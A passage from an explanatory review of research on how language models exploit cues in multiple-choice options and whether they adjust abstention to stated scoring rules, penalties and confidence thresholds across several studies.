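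Ovcharov concludes that the models recognise which options sound like real law. One question asks what children under 14 may do independently. The right answer is that they may perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option changes "minor" to "various". Only "minor" matches the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so someone who knows the code could reject the "various" option without seeing the question.

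Swiss law exams from the LEXam benchmark are a useful comparison because their options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

### Flaw or legitimate inference?

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* treats models' success without seeing the question as evidence that multiple-choice tests contain shortcuts, because picking out a right answer can be easier than producing one. Balepur and colleagues argue that such success isn't always a fault, because eliminating false options and working out what the question probably was both take knowledge, and students with partial knowledge do much the same.

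*BenchMarker* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a model that answers correctly from the options alone is using a shortcut or inferring the question. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might choose the can because it is the only one that holds a drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* classifies a question as having a shortcut if models answer it correctly from the options but guess a question different from the original. This rule is sensible but imperfect, since a model can guess the wrong question and still have used relevant knowledge to eliminate options.

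Changing the options gives more direct evidence. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about which of four objects could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle, so it had evidently been relying on the odd one out.

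Whether success without the question matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. Recognising the wording of the Civil Code is legal knowledge, but a judge also has to know which rule applies to the case. A model that scores high without the question may still use the question when it can see it. GPT-5.6 got about 96% right on a sample of the filtered questions when it could read them, so the options alone can't account for its full score.

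Answer options can still influence reasoning when the question is visible, and they don't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on questions about what characters in a story believe when researchers removed the options and asked for a direct answer. With options, the models often looked for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story. But removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56% to 51% when it answered without reasoning.

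*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing the options of several questions into one list and asking the model to match each question to an answer. Spotting a plausible option then helps the model less, because that option may belong to a different question.

### Finding the answer and inferring the score

A model's use of cues is fairly weak evidence that it has worked out how it will be scored. Cues help a model find the right answer, while the scoring rule determines how confident it should be before answering. A model could be very good at spotting cues and still ignore the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5's answers to the hidden ARC questions would earn an average of 0.56 points each under number-right scoring, but would lose an average of 0.77 if each wrong answer cost 3 points (0.557 − 3 × 0.443).

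A model can also use cues without any notion of an examiner. If long options were usually right in its training data, it may favour them out of habit, much as Llama favoured A. Ordinary scoring rules all give right answers more points than wrong ones, so this habit is weak evidence of which rule the model expects. Changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues do, gives better evidence.

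In some traces, the model does refer to an examiner. One model, given four types of chart and no question, reasoned that "the test designer wants to differentiate between these chart types" and chose the least common type. This resembles the 1965 advice to consider the examiner's intent, but the model was trying to work out the right answer rather than how a wrong one would be penalized. The prompt also included an instruction to use "any strategy necessary".

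Balepur and colleagues also added "I don't know" to the options. Accuracy changed by less than five percentage points for the six models they tested on ARC, and they took this as a sign that the models were confident enough not to choose "I don't know". But the prompt didn't mention points, and a habit of always picking a substantive answer would give the same result.

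## Experiments that tell a model the cost of a wrong answer

Researchers can test directly whether models respond to a scoring rule by stating the rule, letting the models decline to answer, and raising the penalty for wrong answers. A model that takes the rule into account should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises. Six groups of researchers published such tests between March 2025 and October 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In some tests, abstention hardly changed even with a 100-point penalty, while in others it rose clearly. The researchers described their scoring in different ways, so the penalties below are all converted to the error penalty L and the threshold t.

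### The same payoffs as an exam and as a gamble

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The multiple-choice questions came from the benchmarks MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology). Each prompt listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, with an instruction to score as high as possible. The model wrote out its reasoning, then gave the letter of an option or N to refuse.

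Two rules were strict, with L = 4 (t = 0.8) and L = 8 (t = 0.89). Two were lenient, with thresholds of t = 0.2 and t = 0.11. Every question had four options, so a blind guess was worth making under the lenient rules.

Under one extreme rule, a correct answer or a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so t = 1 and answering could never improve the score. Models still refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions.

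Wu and colleagues then removed the exam question, kept the payoffs, and let models pick one of four boxes or decline. They had set the models to give the most likely reply each time, so repeating the same prompt would have added little information. Instead, they wrote 100 versions of the gamble, for example with doors in place of boxes. Models declined 93% to 99% of these gambles.

The models could therefore work out that a bet with no upside wasn't worth taking, but they mostly failed to do so when the bet involved answering a physics question. Poor calibration can't explain this, because at t = 1 refusing is at least as good as answering, however confident the model is.

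Under the strict rules, stating the scoring helped only slightly. On GPQA at L = 8, GPT-4o averaged −3.34 points per question when the prompt mentioned neither points nor refusal, and −3.21 when the prompt stated the rule. If it answered every question without the rule, it was right about 52% of the time, far below the 89% needed to break even. The table gives averages across all six models at L = 8.

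| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Rule stated, with steps to follow in one reply | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

For the last row, the researchers split the task into three calls, or separate requests to the model. They first asked for an answer, without mentioning points. They then asked how likely that answer was to be right, and finally whether to submit it under the scoring rule. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not consistently help.

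Wu and colleagues argue that the models already had the three skills they needed (answering, estimating confidence and weighing expected values) but struggled to combine them. They had another model check the replies for explicit expected-value calculations, and found far more of them with separate calls. In one reply with such a calculation, a model that was 95% sure worked out that answering at L = 8 was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, and answered. In another, the model was equally sure but reasoned vaguely that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain, which would have led it to decline even though answering had a positive expected value.

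Separate calls also improved the confidence estimates in most cases. The second call showed the model only the letter it had chosen, without its reasoning. When the researchers included the reasoning, the models became less well calibrated, and final scores were worse in 10 of 12 comparisons. Rereading its own argument may make a model too confident in its answer.

The third call is close to the box gamble, since the model already has a probability and no longer has to solve anything. On GPQA, GPT-4o seems to have then applied the threshold fairly literally. With separate calls, it averaged −0.05 at L = 8 but −1.12 at L = 4, where answering everything would have given about −1.4. It probably refused most questions at the higher penalty and answered most at the lower one. That would happen if most of its confidence estimates fell between 80% and 89%, which is much too high for a model that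 was right about half the time.

Even with separate calls, all six models averaged below zero on GPQA under both strict rules, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Under lenient rules, the procedure hurt performance. GPT-4o-mini's score on GPQA at t = 0.2 fell from 0.25 to 0.12 because it refused questions on which a blind guess would have gained points on average. The researchers sensibly suggest not offering the option to refuse in such cases.

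Two models trained to reason at length did no better. Stating the rule at L = 8 changed o3-mini's GPQA score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Using separate calls raised the scores to −0.52 and −0.23, respectively.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Larger penalties didn't help either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer, which put the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99. They told the models the penalty, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from MedQA, GPQA and the grade-school maths set GSM8K.

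The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty. At a penalty of L = 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score zero. Models built for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

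Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override a trained habit of answering, and they then retrain models with penalties. The GSM8K results are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. A well-calibrated model that is 95% sure of every answer on an easy test should answer every question at penalties of 1 and 5, and decline only at the two largest penalties. The lack of change between penalties of 25 and 100 is harder to explain this way, as are the GPQA results.

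*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports a similar experiment called RiskEval, in which the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100. It tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K, part of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions that most of these models usually got wrong. The prompt called the model "a careful expert test-taker", stated the points, and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence level.

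The abstention rate on HLE barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The researchers then tried a second prompt that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but it made a negligible difference.

Since the models had reported their confidence, the researchers could also calculate how they would have scored if a fixed rule had decided when to answer. They kept an answer if the stated confidence reached the threshold and otherwise counted it as an abstention. To compare penalties of different sizes, they divided all scores by 1 + L, so a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The table shows some of the results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

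| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |

All ten models' scores improved on HLE, but none reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest, because its stated confidence was so low that a threshold above 90% would have removed almost all its answers. The improvement therefore shows mainly that these models should have abstained more often, and doesn't show that they knew which of their answers were right. Results on GPQA are better evidence that stated confidence is useful. Averaged over all penalties, every model's score improved again, and nine of the ten ended up above zero.

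Overconfidence also explains part of why abstention stayed flat, since an overconfident model can follow the rule and still answer. At these penalties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions to answer or abstain on HLE matched its stated confidence 62% of the time. GPT-5-nano's decisions matched only 19% of the time, so its problem was mostly a failure to apply the threshold.

### What stating the rule changed on SimpleQA

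Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the threshold rose. In February 2026 they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They first asked each question with no scoring rule (the closed rubric), then added rules with thresholds of t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

According to Moon, who reused their prompts, the line for t = 0.75 began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and continued with a statement that an abstention would count as 75% correct. For t = 0, the instruction was never to abstain.

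The table compares the replies with and without a stated rule. The two columns for the plain question show the same replies scored in two ways.

| Model | L = 0, plain question | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, plain question | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

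At L = 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the plain-question columns can also be used to calculate each model's abstention rate. GPT-5 got 49% of questions right and scored 0.05, so it got about 44% wrong and abstained on about 7%. The same calculation gives abstention rates of about 4% for Grok 4, 1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The instruction never to abstain had almost no effect on three of the models because they were already answering nearly every question, as if only accuracy counted. Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained more often, and the instruction alone raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. If it obeyed completely and its other answers stayed the same, it correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had previously skipped.

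At L = 1, stating the rule raised all four scores. Grok 4 gained the most, 0.20 points per question, and Gemini 3 Pro the least. This may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro made fewer mistakes to begin with and so had less to gain by declining to answer.

With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four average scores were below zero. At L = 3, the score is negative exactly when fewer than 75% of the answers given are right, yet the models had been told to answer only if their chance of being right was above 75%. They declined more often, but they either overestimated their chances or didn't apply the threshold. The rule may still have helped at L = 3. Replies to the plain questions would have averaged roughly −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and between −0.5 and −0.9 for the others at that penalty, so a score could have improved a good deal and still been negative.

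A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows a much larger response. On plain SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%, answered 16.0% correctly, and answered 20.8% incorrectly. When told never to abstain, it declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. The accuracy of o4-mini, which had rarely declined before, stayed at about 20%, so GPT-5-mini's extra guesses put it ahead of o4-mini on accuracy.

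GPT-5-mini also chose well which questions to leave blank. When it could abstain, it got 43% of the questions it answered right. When told never to abstain, it got only about 9% of the additional questions right, assuming its original answers stayed the same. A human examinee who did this would look sensible under both sets of instructions. But the result is stronger evidence that the model could control its abstention than that it reasoned from a scoring rule, because an order never to abstain is easy to follow without considering points.

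### Thresholds without points

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) did not use points. It converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on them.

The models first answered without being able to abstain. The researchers measured each model's confidence in these answers from the probability it gave to its chosen option, corrected using a separate set of 1,000 questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

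Low confidence in the first round was a strong predictor of abstention in the second, much stronger than a question's general difficulty or topic. A model that compared its confidence with an internal threshold would behave this way, but a correlation alone can't prove that this is the mechanism.

To test whether Gemma's confidence affects how often it abstains, the researchers altered the model's internal activity. They took the average activity on 25 questions where its confidence was high, subtracted the average for 25 where it was low, and added or subtracted the difference as Gemma read each of 500 questions. Adding the difference made Gemma abstain less often, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more often.

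In the final part, the researchers gave each model an explicit confidence threshold. The model had to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if its confidence was above the threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. So these models have a usable confidence signal and can act on it, which makes the lack of such a signal a less likely explanation where their abstention rate stays flat elsewhere.

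The experiment is less informative about how models respond to scoring, because Kumaran and colleagues supplied the threshold and the procedure and did not penalize wrong answers. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. That was reasonable for a study of how abstention works, but it means the remaining models don't reliably show how many models would respond this way.

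### A nine-point penalty on impossible problems

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models on questions about steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks. In half of the questions, the load was more than the beam could carry or the speed was high enough to burst the disk, so at least one of the requested quantities didn't exist. The right reply to those questions was "cannot solve", which the ordinary prompt already allowed.

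For eight models, the researchers repeated the questions with an added paragraph. In it, they set L = 9, gave zero points for "cannot solve", and told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% confident. The table combines the results for beams and disks. A call that returned no usable reply doesn't count as declining.

| Model | Impossible designs declined (of 38), no penalty | With penalty | Solvable designs declined (of 38), no penalty | With penalty |
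|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 36 | 0 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 | 31 | 18 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the cleanest improvement. With the penalty, both declined every impossible disk and more of the impossible beams, and neither declined a solvable design. Without the penalty, they had often already found what they needed to decline an impossible design. In 27 replies, they stated that the design exceeded its limit, or printed a limit below the stated value, and then reported the problem as solved.

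Yang and Wang call it a false alarm when a model declines a solvable design, but some false alarms were good decisions under the stated rule. Without the penalty, GPT-6-Luna had fully solved only 6 of the 38 solvable designs, so with a threshold of 90% it had good reason to decline most of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 had solved 14 of 20 solvable beams, which is also below 90%, so declining those was defensible. Declining 7 disks was harder to justify, because it had solved 17 of 18. Gemini 3.8 Flash had solved all 38 designs and lost points by declining 10 of them.

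The samples are small, and only two of the increases in the table, those for Opus 4.8 on impossible disks and Haiku 5.5 on solvable beams, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers tested only one penalty, so they couldn't check whether abstention would keep rising with the threshold. They note that the added paragraph also drew attention to the option of declining to answer, which might have had the same effect without any mention of points.

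### Why abstention rose in some experiments and stayed flat in others

| Experiment | Questions | L | t | What the prompt specified | Abstention as the penalty or threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Medicine, general knowledge, science | 0.125 to 8, and two extremes | 0 to 1 | Points | Too low under strict rules |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Maths, medicine, science | 1 to 100 | 0.5 to 0.99 | Penalty and request to maximise score | Near zero throughout |
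| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | Expert questions, science, maths | 0.1 to 100 | 0.09 to 0.99 | Points and request for best answer | Almost flat |
| Kalai and colleagues | Short factual questions | 0 to 9 | 0 to 0.9 | Threshold and partial credit | Rose |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Factual questions, multiple choice | None | Varied | Threshold and procedure | Rose |
| Yang and Wang | Engineering problems | 9 | 0.9 | Points and threshold | Rose sharply in four of eight models |

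Differences in difficulty may explain some of the flat results on GSM8K, because a model that can answer correctly gains nothing by declining. But they can't explain the flat results on HLE, where all ten models did worse at high penalties than if they had declined every question. The type of question is a more plausible explanation. Two of the three experiments in which abstention rose used SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, and a model may detect that it lacks a date more easily than it detects a mistake in a long derivation. However, the third used engineering problems, which require long calculations.

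Within the Claude Opus series, newer models are clearly better at rejecting impossible designs. With no penalty, versions 4.8, 5 and 5.5 declined 5, 10 and 38 of them. Across the six experiments, however, a model's age explains little about how it responds to a stated penalty. GPT-4o barely responded to stated points on GPQA, yet followed thresholds on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini hardly changed its abstention rate in RiskEval, but on SimpleQA it went from declining most questions to declining almost none. Both models could adjust how often they declined, so the difference must have come from the questions or the prompts.

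All six groups gave models a way to abstain, so having that option can't by itself be the explanation. How a prompt describes the option does seem to matter. The RiskEval prompt included abstention as an option, followed by a request for the model's best answer, which a model could easily take as a request to answer anyway. When Yang and Wang changed only the sentence that explained when to decline, without mentioning points, Claude Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible beams instead of 3. It rejected 14 when each requested quantity had its own "cannot solve" option, but that further improvement didn't carry over consistently to new designs.

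The clearest difference is whether the prompt stated the confidence threshold. In all three experiments where abstention rose, researchers gave the threshold as a percentage. In the other three, they gave models the points and left them to derive it. A model that reads "−9 for an incorrect answer" has to convert that to 90%, estimate its own chance of being right and compare the two, all while solving the problem. Stating the threshold removes the first step.

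The second RiskEval prompt fits this pattern because it instructed models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, without specifying how confident they had to be. The results from separate calls also fit, since models did much better once they could consider the payoffs on their own. Similarly, when Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and no feasible ones. It had accepted 21 of those impossible designs when asked for a full solution.

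This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in their models and questions. Kalai and colleagues briefly tried penalties in place of partial credit and saw similar performance, so the partial credit probably wasn't responsible. A prompt that states a percentage also tells the model to abstain when its confidence is lower, and a model could follow that instruction while ignoring the points. Moon tested this possibility by varying the wording.

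Even with a stated percentage, the model must estimate its own chance of being right, and the negative scores on SimpleQA at L = 3 and 9 suggest that this remained a problem. To address it, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and counted the reply as an abstention if they didn't. At L = 1, with the rule stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55, with smaller gains for the other two. The check used no outside information. Disagreement between a model's answers showed uncertainty that it had not fully taken into account when it answered once.

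## Whether models follow the scoring rule or its wording

A model may abstain more under a strict scoring rule because it compares its confidence with the rule's threshold, or because the word "abstain", which most questions don't contain, makes it more cautious about everything. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing only the threshold in the prompt. A model that follows the rule should decline some questions at a threshold of 90% that it answers at 50%, while a model that reacts only to the wording should behave the same at both.

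Moon's three requirements for following a threshold are that abstention is available, that the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and that it applies the threshold to that estimate. An abstention rate is evidence only of the first. Researchers have to vary the threshold or supply the probability of being right themselves to test whether the model applies the threshold. They also have to look at which questions the model chose to answer to judge its estimate.

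A model can abstain more often as the threshold rises and still be far from following the scoring rule. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, as Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Those questions had four options, so even a blind guess, with a 25% chance of being right, would have cleared the threshold.

### Offering the words "I abstain"

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models from four families: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. From each family, Moon tested one checkpoint trained on example replies, one trained further on people's or models' preferences between replies, and the released model.

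The questions were short and factual, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Moon tested each checkpoint on 500 of them, using the rule from Kalai and colleagues at three thresholds and also using no rule. Moon then repeated the tests with one line added: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
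|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. It also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by about five points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

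The rate in the second row is already 93% at the lowest threshold and has little room to rise, so its flatness is weak evidence on its own. The checkpoints in the first row answered at least three quarters of the questions on average, so they had room to decline more, but a stricter threshold didn't make them do so.

Moon also reworded the rule at t = 0.75. The third column of the next table marks the prompts that quoted a reply for the model to use, such as "I don't know".

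| Prompt at t = 0.75 | Average abstention | Quotes a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% | No |
| "More than 75% sure", no points | 10% | No |
| Original rule | 20% | No |
| 75% confidence, with a 3-point penalty for mistakes | 24% | Yes |
| 75% probability, with 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% | Yes |
| Permission to say "I don't know", no threshold or points | 55% | Yes |
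| Original rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% | Yes |

Every prompt that quoted a reply produced more abstention than every prompt that didn't, although the closest rates, 24% and 20%, differ only slightly. Simple permission to say "I don't know" had more effect than every prompt that stated a threshold except the one with the "I abstain" line. That line both names the option and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects. But asking for a short reply also restricts the form, and it lowered abstention.

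An extra answer option can change models' answers even when its name is meaningless. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third choice lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Using "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model's response treated "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

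When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the affected problems right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were abstaining on problems they could solve, which goes too far. A model with a 66% chance of being right should decline to answer if the threshold is 75%, and the prompt gave no threshold. In logic problems, "Unknown" can also be a real answer, meaning that the premises don't settle the matter, and both sets of problems include cases where it is correct. Some of the apparent abstentions were therefore probably wrong answers. On questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

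### Decisions that contradict each other

Averages can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also followed individual questions across thresholds. Suppose a model declines to name a film's director at t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, but names one at t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9. Declining implies that the model gives itself at most a 75% chance of being right, while answering implies more than 90%, so no single estimate fits both decisions.

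Moon used five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.99, which allow 32 patterns of answering and declining. Only six are consistent with a fixed belief: answering at all five thresholds, declining at all five, or switching once from answering to declining as the threshold rose. A model that decided by coin toss at each threshold would contradict itself on 81% of questions (26/32). A model that always answered or always declined would never contradict itself.

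Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints contradicted themselves on an average of 13.5% of questions. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints did so on 30% to 40%, and the others on less than 9%. The lower rates are unimpressive because those checkpoints answered nearly every question.

A contradiction doesn't prove that the model ignored the threshold. Reading "99%" might make a model doubt an answer it would otherwise trust, so that its belief changes along with the rule. Some decisions are also close to random. When Moon asked the released OLMo 3 model 100 questions five times each at the same threshold, with random sampling on, the model's five decisions all agreed on only 45 questions. Random sampling was off in the main experiment, but a small change in the prompt could still change decisions that are this close to random.

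With the "I abstain" line, contradictions were rare because the checkpoints declined almost everything. The released OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5. That would be perfect compliance if its confidence was below 50% on each one, and when forced to answer those questions it got only 32% right. But when Moon asked this model how likely its answers were to be correct, it gave estimates of 90% or more for 93% of them. If those estimates reflected its actual confidence, it should have answered those questions.

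### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold only because it can't estimate its chance of being correct. To remove this difficulty, Moon's prompts for 50 questions included the answer the checkpoint had given when told never to abstain, the probability that this answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The checkpoint then had to choose between giving that answer and abstaining.

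The stated probability ranged from 20% to 95%. At 80%, for example, a compliant model gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. At 40% it withholds the answer under both thresholds, and at 95% it gives the answer under both. Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90% in cases where the decision should change, and subtracted the fall in cases where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

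A model that switched at exactly the right points, but gradually rather than abruptly, could score as low as 0.05 on this measure. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint became more likely to answer than to abstain. For the released OLMo 3 model, this switching point was 55% at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9. It rose by only 13 percentage points as the threshold rose by 40. In the Tulu 3 checkpoints, it moved in the wrong direction.

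The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability supplied in the prompt, so their results partly reflect disagreement with that probability. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its results more likely reflect a failure to apply the threshold.

The checkpoints did better when Moon replaced the question and answer with an unspecified quiz question. Their average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu and colleagues had found something similar when models declined a bad gamble on boxes but accepted the same odds on a physics question. A specific answer seems to distract models from the arithmetic, even when they no longer have to work it out.

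### Larger open models

Moon ran a smaller version of the experiment on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 percentage points. Several could have abstained much more often. Phi-4 went from 38% to 41%, and Mistral 7B stayed at 50%.

Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, could apply a threshold when given the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 in Moon's test of only 20 questions. Their abstention on ordinary questions still rose by only about three points, so their ability to compare two stated numbers did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

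OLMo 2 32B shows that a model can score well without adjusting to the scoring rule. With the original rule at t = 0.75, it averaged +0.33 points per question on the penalty scale, where abstaining on everything earns zero. This implies that about 88% of the answers it gave were right. Its selection of questions to answer suited that threshold, but it abstained on 40% of questions at t = 0.5, 36% at t = 0.75 and 37% at t = 0.9, although the rule called for more abstention as t rose.

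None of these models is close to the frontier, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. In three families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when given the probability, so model size may explain part of the difference. The results also don't show how the same models would treat a stated rule on longer problems, because all the questions had short factual answers.

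### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

The rule from Kalai and colleagues gives credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. The two are arithmetically equivalent, but a model may respond to them differently, as people do. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both the credit and the penalty on PopQA. Its prompt stated the points and asked for a confidence level with each answer. It also asked for a best guess after each "I don't know", to check whether the model had been right to abstain.

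Suppose a correct answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b* and "I don't know" earns *c*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering is better when *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) > *c*, which means *p* must be above (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*). The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs that the researchers tried on GPT-5 mini. The shares of questions answered in the second and fourth rows are calculated from the reported error rates.

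| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut the share of questions it answered from 69% to 43%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining matters far more than the penalty. This describes the behaviour correctly, but the model wasn't following the scoring rule in either case. In the last row, it still answered more than two fifths of the questions even though "I don't know" earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

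Introducing a reward for abstaining had more effect than increasing it. With a penalty of 1 and no stated reward, GPT-5 mini answered 85% of questions. It answered 69% with a reward of 0.2 and 65% with a reward of 0.8. GPT-4o mini went from 68% to 62% and then 61%. The first change raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 60%, and the second raises it from 60% to 90%, so a model following the scoring rule would probably have changed more at the second.

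This would explain why Moon found almost no effect from raising the threshold. In that rule the threshold is also the reward for abstaining, so Moon was changing the size of an existing reward. The first step in the *I-CALM* experiment changed the prompt's wording as well as the numbers, because the sentence about points hadn't previously mentioned "I don't know". The wording may have caused most of the effect.

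Zong and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the threshold. The results barely differed. A model that followed the rule would behave this way, but so would one that ignored the size of the numbers.

Wording alone had a clear effect on how often GPT-5 mini answered. The full *I-CALM* prompt adds five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the payoffs fixed at +1, −1 and +0.4, adding these principles lowered the share of questions the model answered from 69% to 56%. This drop was about three times the effect of raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8.

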